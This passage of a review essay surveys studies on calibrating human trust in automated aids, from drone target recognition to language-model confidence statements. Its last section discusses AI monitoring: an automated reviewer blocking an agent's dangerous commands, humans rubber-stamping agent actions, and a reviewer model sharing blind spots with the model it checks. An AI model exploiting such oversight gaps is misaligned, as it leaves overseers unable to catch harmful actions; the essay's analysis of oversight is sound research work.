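4. Show a prompt if the mismatch recurs. In the experiment, the operator had to make the wrong choice at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two.

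The method relies on Lee and Moray's idea that operators compare trust with self-confidence, so it needs no questionnaire.

Okamura and Yamada tested the method on overtrust, using a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect the road or examined a picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time until a storm began, and 50% afterward. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants knew that manual inspection was right about 75% of the time, but they never learned whether a particular inspection was right.

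One group received no prompt. The others received a red warning sign, a falling tone, an animated drone with cartoon eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." The analysis covers the 116 of 194 participants who completed at least 15 checkpoints.

| Prompt | Manual inspections before the storm | Manual inspections in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
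| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who received no prompt hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the reliability indicator. All four groups with prompts inspected by hand more often during the storm than before it, but only the written message produced a reliably higher rate than no prompt. The NDIA presentation therefore overstates this result when it reports that any kind of prompt improved calibration.

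People who saw the message were also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (p = 0.04), but overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the five groups (p = 0.18). Still, the accuracy figures are close to what people's choices between manual and automatic inspection would produce. Manual inspections in the storm were right about 88% of the time. Expected accuracy is 74% if 63% of inspections are manual and the rest are automatic, and 58% if only 22% are manual. The message probably helped, but the groups of 18 to 29 people may have been too small to confirm it.

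It is less certain that the message changed anyone's trust. The message is close to an instruction, and participants could follow it without trusting the drone any less. Some of the reliance counted as overtrust may also have been an attempt to save time. Okamura and Yamada estimated that inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and the limit was 510.

The method also assumes that the system can estimate both success rates. The experimenters set the drone's reliability themselves, but a real aid in unfamiliar weather may not detect that it has become less reliable. An aid that overestimated its own reliability would stay silent when the operator trusted it too much, or prompt a sensible operator to trust it more. In a companion experiment with 70 people, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada found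 that a simple cue could correct undertrust as well as overtrust, so accurate estimates matter in both cases.

### Machines that assess themselves

An image classifier calculates a probability for each possible label, and designers often display the highest probability as the classifier's confidence. This number can be high even when the label is wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to predict whether the classifier's label was right.

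Participants worked with two classifiers, each of which labelled 80% of images correctly. One used the ordinary probability to determine when to request help, and the other used the second network. For each of 50 images, participants had five seconds to decide whether to label it themselves or leave it to the classifier. They then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust.

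Trust was about 34% higher for the self-assessing classifier in one round of the experiment and 52% higher in another. Both classifiers labelled equally accurately, so accuracy alone does not justify the difference. Some of the extra trust was deserved, however, because the self-assessing classifier was better at asking for help when it needed it, which made it more useful. The size of the increase does not show whether trust ended up at the right level.

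In the first round, participants left a wrong label uncorrected 2.4 times per session with the self-assessing classifier, compared with 4.8 times with the other. They also took over unnecessarily 4.1 times instead of 9.4. If they had just trusted the machine more, they would have taken over less often but left more mistakes uncorrected. Both kinds of reliance error fell, so reliance became more selective, and the accuracy of the final labels rose from 90% to 95%.

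However, this selectivity may have come from the machine. A participant who helped whenever the classifier requested help, without judging how far to trust it, would also have made fewer errors of both kinds with the better classifier. The study shows that accurate requests for help improve reliance, but not that people's trust became better calibrated. A stronger test would add a less accurate classifier with equally good self-assessment and see whether trust fell. The sample was also small, and all 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which ran the study and has a patent pending on the method.

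### How much should the system show?

More detailed feedback takes longer to read, which matters when the operator's hands and eyes are busy. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied this with a robot arm under shared control. The user steers with a joystick while the robot estimates which object the user wants and helps to reach it. The arm's movement is a weighted average:

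movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The weight α rises as the robot becomes more confident about the goal. If the robot infers the wrong goal, the user has to steer against it, often without knowing why the arm is resisting.

Twenty-five people used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table, both without feedback and with four kinds of it. Sparse visual feedback showed a box around the object the robot had chosen. Rich visual feedback showed boxes around all the candidates, with names, colours and confidence figures. Sparse auditory feedback was the spoken name of the chosen object whenever the choice changed, and rich auditory feedback added spoken confidence figures for the most likely candidates.

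All four kinds of feedback helped the robot and the user agree on a goal, and the robot's estimate of the goal changed less often. The richer versions gave no reliable additional benefit. A user who can see that the robot has chosen the wrong bottle knows which way to push the joystick and does not need the confidence figures for the other bottles.

Only sparse visual feedback raised trust reliably, and only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The difference between the tasks may be due to chance, because the same display raised average trust almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28. Belsare and colleagues did not compare trust with how often the robot inferred the right goal, so they could not tell whether the increase improved calibration. Some of the increase was probably justified, since the robot pursued the right goal more of the time when people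 could see what it had inferred.

The amount of information people preferred differed between tasks. In the shelving task, 52% liked the rich visual display best and 24% the sparse one, but in the cluttered sorting task, 16% chose the rich display and 48% the sparse one. One participant liked the confidence figures in the shelving task but did not look at them while sorting.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

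An explanation helps an operator reject wrong advice if it contains something the operator can check. If the drone's aid labels a vehicle as a tank and highlights a turret, the operator can look for the turret and may find a pile of branches instead. An explanation that the vehicle resembles tanks in the training pictures sounds reasonable but gives the operator nothing to look for. Rehman's literature review similarly concludes that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether people can use them to verify the output.

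*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from language models. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. According to *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people are also more likely to question an AI when its visual and written explanations conflict. Inconsistencies can therefore be useful to the reader, and a system that hides them may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

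The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that explanations can make decisions more accurate by persuading people to follow advice, without helping them judge it. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice they rejected did not improve (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them). As with the fuller display in the same experiment, decisions became more accurate mainly because the AI was usually right.

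In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. The correlations were small, and may only reflect that people who already distrust an AI are more inclined to check its evidence.

Persuasion could still help an operator who trusts a good system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this will reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance. But low trust is sometimes justified. If an operator doubts the aid because of the darkness, a persuasive explanation could lead them to accept a wrong label.

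*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment, in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced overreliance in some settings, but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

### What language models express and what readers believe

A language model assigns probabilities to possible words, and researchers can use these to calculate its internal confidence in an answer, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with people's estimates of the model's accuracy, using three older models, including GPT-3.5. The 301 participants read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

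On multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information that the text did not convey.

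Wording and length both affected readers' confidence in the models' answers. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. Readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident in answers with no explanation. The longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

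Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings of answers where the two agreed. Participants' confidence was then closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Wording that signals doubt would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

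Hedging has to be informative to help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle task and rated how likely it was that a worker had placed the right piece. When the worker's messages were generic, ratings were no higher for right pieces than for wrong ones. With hedged messages, ratings were 27.7 points higher for right pieces, about the same difference as when the puzzle board was visible. When the model did its own hedging, its hedges made people more doubtful overall, but the difference between right and wrong pieces was only 8.8 points.

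Models do not reliably give an accurate figure when asked to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two were better calibrated than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. The problem is worse on hard tasks. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the gap between 12 models' average stated confidence and their accuracy ranged from −2.5 to 41 percentage points on standard tasks, and from 20 to 63 points on hard ones. Users may therefore get the least reliable confidence figures on their hardest questions.

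The confidence a model reports also depends on how researchers ask for it. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's. The paper recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking how likely that answer is to be right.

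Language models may misstate their confidence partly because of how they represent it internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models, the internal signal that tracks accuracy was almost separate from the one that determines stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal substantially reduced the calibration error.

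Training can also reduce overconfidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers trained a small model to state its confidence more accurately. On one set of questions, the share of its wrong answers that it gave more than 50% confidence fell from 92.2% to 4.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 36%. However, a model that gave every answer 36% confidence would score even better on this measure, and readers would still not know which answers to doubt.

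## What would comprehensive feedback include, and has it been tested?

"Comprehensive feedback" here means feedback that covers the outcome, the reasons for it, the system's limits and the operator's own judgement. After a night mission, the drone operator might learn that a vehicle the aid labelled as a tank was a lorry, that the aid mistook a pipe on the lorry's roof for a gun, that the aid is right only 60% of the time in the dark, and that their own eyes are less reliable at night than they think. The term is not established in the studies described so far, which mostly test one kind of information at a time.

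None of the studies below gave people all four parts. Some tested one part not yet discussed, and a few combined two.

### Going back over a mission

The US Army's after-action review, which dates from the 1970s, is a well-known method for learning from a mission. Participants compare what was supposed to happen with what happened, work out why the two differed, and agree on what to change. Researchers have adapted it into AAR/AI, a version for people who assess AI agents. Tests of AAR/AI have mainly measured whether reviewers find the agent's faults. Finding a fault does not show how common it is, so a reviewer who finds many faults may still trust the agent too much or too little.

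A review can reveal patterns that are hard to see one case at a time. Suppose the aid labels 20 vehicles by day, 19 of them correctly, and 20 at night, 12 of them correctly. The operator rejects 6 of the correct labels by day and accepts 7 of the 8 wrong ones at night. Sorting these 13 mistakes by time of day shows that the operator trusts the aid too little by day and too much at night. In the order they happened, the mistakes look unrelated.

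An operator who learns during a review that a label was wrong may falsely remember having doubted it, so a record of trust made during the mission would help. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tested a way to make one. Twenty-eight people, 11 of them with military service, used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested flight paths, alternating between three minutes of good suggestions and three minutes of poor ones. Participants could change their trust rating, from 1 to 5, at any time by pressing a single key, and they received regular prompts to update it.

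The ratings matched behaviour to some extent, in that people were more likely to accept suggestions unread when they had reported high trust. In the first phase, ratings averaged only slightly higher when the suggestions were good (2.98) than when they were poor (2.66), even though poor suggestions could send a drone into smoke. Participants too often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them. The ratings had no meaningful correlation with mission success, perhaps because people read 81% of the sets of suggestions before deciding and so had little need to rely on trust.

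Despite its title, the study did not test a way of calibrating trust. Participants never reviewed their ratings afterwards, so it is still unknown whether such a record makes a review more useful.

### Feedback on the operator's own judgement

Operators who know exactly how accurate an aid is can still make worse decisions if they overrate their own accuracy. Suppose the aid is right 75% of the time at dusk. An operator who is right 65% of the time by eye but believes he is right 85% of the time will overrule the aid, and will make 10 fewer correct decisions in every 100 than if he had followed it.

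Emergency doctors may have made this mistake with a highly accurate aid for diagnosing heart disease. Once its use became voluntary, they used it for only 2.8% of patients. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) gives this example and reports three experiments testing whether overconfidence leads people to neglect such aids.

Participants read five facts about a person, such as age and political party, and judged whether that person thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. They also estimated the probability that their answer was right. Participants with access to the aid, a statistical equation, could click a button to see its prediction, and they knew it had been right on 77% of earlier cases. After a practice block, participants judged 60 more people without feedback. The table shows how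 four kinds of feedback during or after practice affected the results of this final test. The middle two rows come from one experiment and average over its groups.

| Feedback | Opened the prediction, without and with feedback | Overconfidence, without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer after each practice case | 43%, 30% | 12 points, 11 points |
| Graph of own confidence and accuracy | 33%, 38% | 7 points, 6 points |
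| Prompts to think about disagreements with the equation | 28%, 44% | 7 points, 7 points |
| Graph, then questions about it from memory | 48%, 68% | 10 points, 6 points |

Only the last method reduced overconfidence reliably. People saw the graph, then had to enter their average confidence, their accuracy, and how far and in which direction they should adjust. They could not continue until their answers were correct. The plain graph came with just one question, which people could answer while looking at it. The prompts made people open the prediction more often, but perhaps only by making them familiar with it.

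With the questions, accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Average confidence was 74% in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed because accuracy rose. Participants did better because they overruled the equation less often. They did not get better at choosing when to overrule it. When they did, they were right about 25% of the time without the feedback and 20% with it, though they believed they had been right in more than half of these cases. Accepting every prediction would have given about 74% accuracy.

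This is still useful, since the feedback corrected disuse without giving participants new information about the aid. But the equation outperformed the participants, as did the AI in the dating experiments by Ahn and colleagues. If the equation had been worse, the same loss of self-confidence could have led people to follow bad advice. Trainers should therefore pair this feedback with accurate information about the aid.

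### Feedback on how people and machines use clues

Outcome feedback can show people that they are often wrong without showing why. In the juror task, people's views on sex before marriage were the best single clue, giving the right answer 70% of the time. Political party gave the right answer 60% of the time, no better than answering "yes" to every case. Someone who relied mainly on party would see that many of their answers were wrong but might never learn that relying on party was the reason.

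Psychologists use the term "cognitive feedback" for information about how a judgement works. It can describe the task (how well each clue predicts the answer) or the person (how much weight they give each clue). *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration* (1994) found, as an earlier experiment had, that people needed information about the task to improve. The display format and the amount of elaboration made little difference. On this evidence, the drone operator needs to know how well a vehicle's size separates tanks from lorries, not just how heavily they depend on it.

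The same analysis can be applied to a machine. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), participants identified aircraft with aids of different quality. Some received feedback about the aid based on the lens model, which compares the weight a judge gives each clue with the clue's real value. Participants with this feedback performed significantly better than those without it and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust also matched the aid's quality more closely, one of the few direct demonstrations that feedback improved calibration.

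The feedback described only the aid's judgement, so the experiment does not show what happens when operators learn how they weigh clues themselves. It does suggest why knowing how the aid weighs clues is more useful than a single accuracy figure. An operator who knows that the aid depends on engine heat can anticipate that it may mislabel a tank that has stood cold all night, even if it has not yet made that mistake.

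### Teaching where the aid is weak

Few operators have time to study an aid's weights, but a trainer can turn them into simple rules, such as "check the label yourself when trees hide part of the vehicle". *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes introductory training based on such plain-language rules, learned from data. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the term resolution in 1998, also recommended training people to recognise when an aid deserves more or less trust.

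Designers could find the rules by sorting past cases into groups and looking for groups where the aid does unusually badly. They would also need to know how well operators do in each group. Suppose the aid is right 60% of the time for vehicles under trees. The rule above helps an operator who identifies 80% of these vehicles by eye, but it hurts one who identifies only 50%, because that operator is less accurate than the aid.

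A rule also covers only the situations that someone has found, so it would not have warned the Royal Majesty's officers about a loose cable that nobody expected.

### What happens when trainers combine the parts?

The most informative test of a combination comes from research for the US Air Force. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones. A program labelled vehicles in the drones' photographs as friendly or hostile. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept its label without looking at it. The labels were always correct for half the students, but for the other half, one drone's labels were correct only 70% of the time.

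Some students learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every response, which covered both limits and outcomes. The rest received neither. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the detailed statistics. Informed students trusted the faulty drone much less than the other three (p < 0.001), while uninformed students' ratings did not differ reliably between drones. Part of this result is unsurprising, since students who have just heard that one drone is right 70% of the time can repeat that figure as a trust rating.

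The information did not make trust fully specific to each drone. Among the informed students, those with one faulty drone trusted their three perfect drones less than students whose drones were all perfect did. They also checked the perfect drones' labels more often, although they knew these drones made no mistakes. Researchers call this system-wide trust, the opposite of the functional specificity seen in the Berlin experiments.

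Shaw concludes that the information did not improve performance, although informed students with a faulty drone were more accurate than uninformed ones. No group received only the accuracy figures or only the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. De Visser and colleagues add that students who had both the information and training with scenarios had the best checking rates and response times. Their statistics compare informed with uninformed students and do not show how much the training contributed.

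Experience may reduce the spread of distrust from an unreliable system to reliable ones. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, an unreliable drone did not significantly lower experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable drones. Training that corrects this problem in students may therefore benefit professionals less.

Not everything that raises trust belongs in a training programme. In another of Shaw's experiments, 60 people defended ships with either a human partner or one they believed was an autonomous system. Describing the partner as a teammate instead of a tool raised reported trust but did not affect performance. In a follow-up with 60 more people, an exercise in setting goals and clarifying roles raised trust and scores, compared with playing a cooperative computer game first. The exercise may be a good way to start a mission, but neither experiment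 compared trust with how well the partner performed, so participants could have trusted their partner too much.

### When the operator corrects the system

Operators can also give feedback to a system, for instance by correcting labels that engineers can use to retrain it. This could lower trust, because correcting errors makes them memorable, but it could also raise trust by giving operators some control over the system.

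*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a system had tried to draw boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the system was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Half of the participants believed the system was learning from their answers, but its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

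Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. Their earlier study found this, but the new experiment gives it little support. Neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed significantly between the groups, though the difference in estimated accuracy came close (p = 0.050). But people who had corrected the boxes viewed how the system had changed more negatively. Believing that the system was learning made no reliable difference.

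In the other two experiments, 144 and 94 people reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and some also changed the list of words that the program had treated as most relevant. The kind of feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

Participants in all three experiments misjudged how the system's accuracy was changing, whether or not they gave feedback. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text program was getting better, although neither changed. The researchers had excluded anyone who often failed to recognise the system's errors, so the remaining participants had nearly all the information they needed for a correct estimate. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the two systems were judged differently because errors in marking faces are obvious, while the choice of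 relevant words is partly a matter of opinion. But the text program also gave reasons for its answers and the face detector did not, and the experiments cannot show which difference was responsible.

The drone operator therefore still needs to see a count of how often the aid was right, even after correcting labels. The count would show whether the corrections had improved anything.

### One training session for the drone operator

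A session could combine the parts as follows. The third column shows what evidence supports each step.

| Step | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-test | Identifies 60 vehicles by eye, states a confidence for each, then answers questions about a graph of the results | Sieck and Arkes found more use of a good aid |
| 2. Limits and outcomes | Learns the aid's accuracy by day and night, then practises with the right answer after each label | Shaw found better separation of good and bad drones |
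| 3. Reasons | Learns which clues the aid uses and how well they work | The 2008 aircraft experiment found better calibration |
| 4. Failures | Meets wrong labels, unmarked vehicles and a camera that loses its target | The Berlin experiments found more care, but only with the function that had failed |
| 5. Mission and review | Flies a mixed mission, records trust along the way and goes over the decisions afterwards | Recommended, with no direct test of its effect on calibration |
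| 6. Final test | Flies a new mission without feedback | Measures the result of the other steps |

The self-test comes first because the operator needs to know their own accuracy to compare it with the aid's. In the final test, the trainer should count how many right and wrong labels the operator accepts, by day and at night.

Evidence for the separate steps does not show that the whole session works. Some steps may make others unnecessary, and a long session may leave the operator too tired to learn from the review. A fair test would compare the full session with one of the same length that gave feedback only on outcomes. Half of each group should train with a good aid and half with a poor one, because a programme that calibrates trust should raise reliance on the good aid and lower it on the poor one.

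### Do the gains last, transfer and survive an update?

Sieck and Arkes tested people in the same session as the feedback, and the Air Force drone experiment measured its effects during and immediately after the task. These studies and the Berlin experiments don't show what operators would do a month later. Researchers could find out simply by repeating the final test after one month and again after six, without warning the operators which errors to expect.

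Transfer to real work is just as uncertain, partly because little is at stake in training. In a third experiment for the Air Force, Shaw gave 30 people $50 each and told them they could lose either $10 or $40 if they scored badly. Those who could lose $40 took over more of their autonomous partner's work but did not score significantly higher. Similarly, an operator who has learned to rely on the aid in a simulator might stop relying on it when lives depend on the decision, though some extra checking would then be justified.

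Only some of what operators learn with one recognition aid should transfer to another. What they learn about their own eyesight should still apply if they look at the same kind of pictures. But if they learn that one aid is weak at night, they should not assume the same of an aid trained on night-time pictures.

A software update can cause the same problem with a single aid. The calibrated operator in the opening example uses the aid by day and their own eyes at night, and gets 175 of 200 vehicles right. Suppose an update makes the aid right 90% of the time both by day and at night. The aid alone would now get 180 right, but an operator who keeps the old habits would get only 170 (90 by day and 80 at night). The operator does worse than before the update, even though the aid is better overall, because their training fits the old version.

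Old records can slow operators' relearning of how reliable the system is. If a display counts 120 right labels out of 200 at night before the update and 45 out of 50 after it, the combined figure is 66%, below the new version's 90%. Restarting the count solves this but leaves the operator with almost no evidence in the first few missions. A compromise is to count the old record as only ten labels, six of them right, which gives 85% after the same 50 new labels. Engineers could also test each new version on stored pictures from past missions before anyone flies with it, and tell operators where it has become better or worse.

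## Is trust the right thing to correct?

The feedback and training described so far are based on the assumption that operators make mistakes because they trust a machine too much or too little. Critics reply that the cause may be divided attention, or that many of the failures operators miss are not mistakes on their part. Others would change what people use the machine for, or hand the checking to another machine.

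### Divided attention

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey held that training cannot prevent automation bias, and they attributed complacency to limited attention. Operators must divide their attention between manual tasks and monitoring the automation. They tend to favor the manual tasks, which go wrong quickly when neglected, while the automation usually keeps working unwatched. On this account, an operator who learns to trust the automation less still has no attention to spare, and so does not go back to checking it.

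Research on trust and behaviour gives the argument some support. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied a machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A course that lowers trust ratings may therefore change behaviour much less than it changes the ratings.

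Trust seems to influence where people look. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at the automated task less often. Trust in its process or purpose showed no such link. This is a correlation, so it cannot show that lowering trust would make people look more often. But workload cannot fully explain poor monitoring either. In the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, everyone had the same tasks, yet people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it stayed constant.

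Calibrated trust can also help when the operator can't do more checking. Suppose the drone operator has time to check only 50 of 200 labels. Half the labels come from daytime, when the aid is right 95% of the time, and half from night, when it is right 60% of the time. An operator who spreads the checks evenly will catch about 11 of the 45 errors, while one who checks only night labels will catch about 20. The operator gets this gain by trusting the aid less at night than by day, and would not get it by trusting the aid less overall.

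Correcting trust does not help an operator who has no time for checks, or people like the Berlin students who opened the right readings but did not take them in. They need fewer competing tasks or a signal that is hard to overlook.

### Failures that a sensible operator would miss

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for not detecting signals (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). A sensible operator skips some checks and so misses some failures, as the earlier comparison of checking time with repair time showed.

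Suppose a check costs 1 unit and always catches a failure, and an undetected failure costs 500 units. Without a check, the expected cost of a case is 500 times the failure rate. Checking is worthwhile only if that exceeds 1 unit, so the failure rate must be above 1 in 500.

| Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 cases | Cost of never checking | Cost of always checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
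| 1 in 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the best policy is to check nothing and miss all ten failures. An investigator looking into one of those failures would find that the operator had not checked for months, and could easily mistake this sensible policy for complacency.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* worked out the best checking strategy for a flight simulation and compared it with data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, which would not be expected if they were complacent. In this model, the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In the example above, the best strategy depends on the failure rate, so whether people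 are judged complacent can depend on what the modeller penalizes.

Defenders of calibration can accept nearly all of this. An operator cannot look up the true failure rate and has to act on an estimate, which is a large part of trust. In the example, an error in that estimate matters only if it changes whether the operator checks. An operator who believes the rate is 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 100 will skip the checks and lose 4 units per case. One who believes it is 1 in 10,000 when it is 1 in 1,000 is also wrong by a factor of ten, but loses nothing because not checking is still the right policy.

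In some accidents, operators also monitored less than was sensible. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. If comparing the two navigation receivers took $10 worth of an officer's time and would have prevented the grounding, the comparison was worth making at any failure rate above 1 in 700,000.

The case is harder when the reviewer does not bear the full loss from a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If only 50 of the 500 units fall on the reviewer, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer at failure rates above 1 in 50, but for the organisation at rates above 1 in 500. At 1 in 100, a reviewer with perfectly calibrated trust would still skip the checks. Because the reviewer's trust is already accurate, the remedy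 is to change what the reviewer gains or loses.

### Should people adapt to the machine?

Calibration adjusts people's trust to fit the machine as it is. Benk and Sokol argue that this suits only some decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but shelter and footing mattered too.

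According to Benk and Sokol, calibration needs three conditions that such decisions do not meet:

- There must be a right answer. A map can settle which path is shorter, but nothing available at the fork can settle which one will not lead to an injury.
- The standard for judging the machine must stay the same. An AI system may change what its user believes or wants, and with it the standard.
- Someone must already have settled the options and goals. The hiker could also wait for the fog to clear, seek higher ground, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, and a study that counts only accepted and rejected advice leaves these choices out.

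Decision theorists call a problem "small-world" if its possible states and consequences are known, and "large-world" if they are not. Benk and Sokol conclude that AI should help people facing large-world problems work out their goals and choose how to decide, instead of only offering an answer to accept or reject. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, similarly note that capable, interactive AI has challenged the older view of machines as performing well-defined tasks under human supervision.

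One answer is that large-world problems contain small-world ones. Whatever the hiker's goals, it helps to know whether the tool is usually right about distances. Benk and Sokol accept this, but object that researchers apply calibration to every kind of decision without asking whether its assumptions hold.

Defenders can also argue that the person doesn't have to do all the adapting. Engineers can close the gap between trust and capability just as well by improving the machine. Lee and See themselves offered their review to help design systems that require people to manage imperfect automation. A designer who learns that operators trust the aid too much at night can train it on night-time pictures, or have it stop labelling after dark.

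A more formal defence is to state the goals and payoffs explicitly and compare people with an ideal decision-maker, as the decision-theoretic framework described earlier does. Benk and Sokol reply that this works only once someone has settled what the problem is, and they seem to be right. But their own alternative is hard to test, because they would judge a decision by how well its structure reflected the person's goals and whether the strategy was suitable, and they do not say how to score either. They also concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

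### Should another machine do the checking?

If people review an agent's actions badly, a second program could do the reviewing instead. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer, an AI model, on the dangerous commands from its experiment with paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, only slightly more than the automated reviewer alone.

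Among the flagged sessions from real use, 2.4% of those with automated review contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan start with automated review by default from version 2.1.283.

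The result also changes the checking example, because a check that catches only 13.6% of failures saves 68 units per failure instead of 500. It is therefore worthwhile only if the failure rate is above 1 in 68. An organisation can respond by dropping human checks or improving them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for better human checks. It starts from what the psychologist Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able the operator is to take over when it fails. The paper argues that supervising an agent means approving a long stream of actions that arrive faster than anyone can study them, which tires people and gradually erodes the skill and judgement that supervision needs. It adds that if developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals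 count as successes, and training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

Proposals include changes to both the software and the workplace. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, do some of the work unaided to keep up their skills, and rotate between tasks. Organisations could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. Automated checks would supplement human review by verifying properties that do not require judgement.

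The evidence for lasting damage is still thin. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from self-reports, other kinds of automation, or short studies of tasks such as essay writing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals together, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

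Even with automated review, someone has to decide how far to trust the reviewer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that an automated reviewer usually comes from the same model family as the system that produced the work. The two may share weaknesses, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the work is sound.

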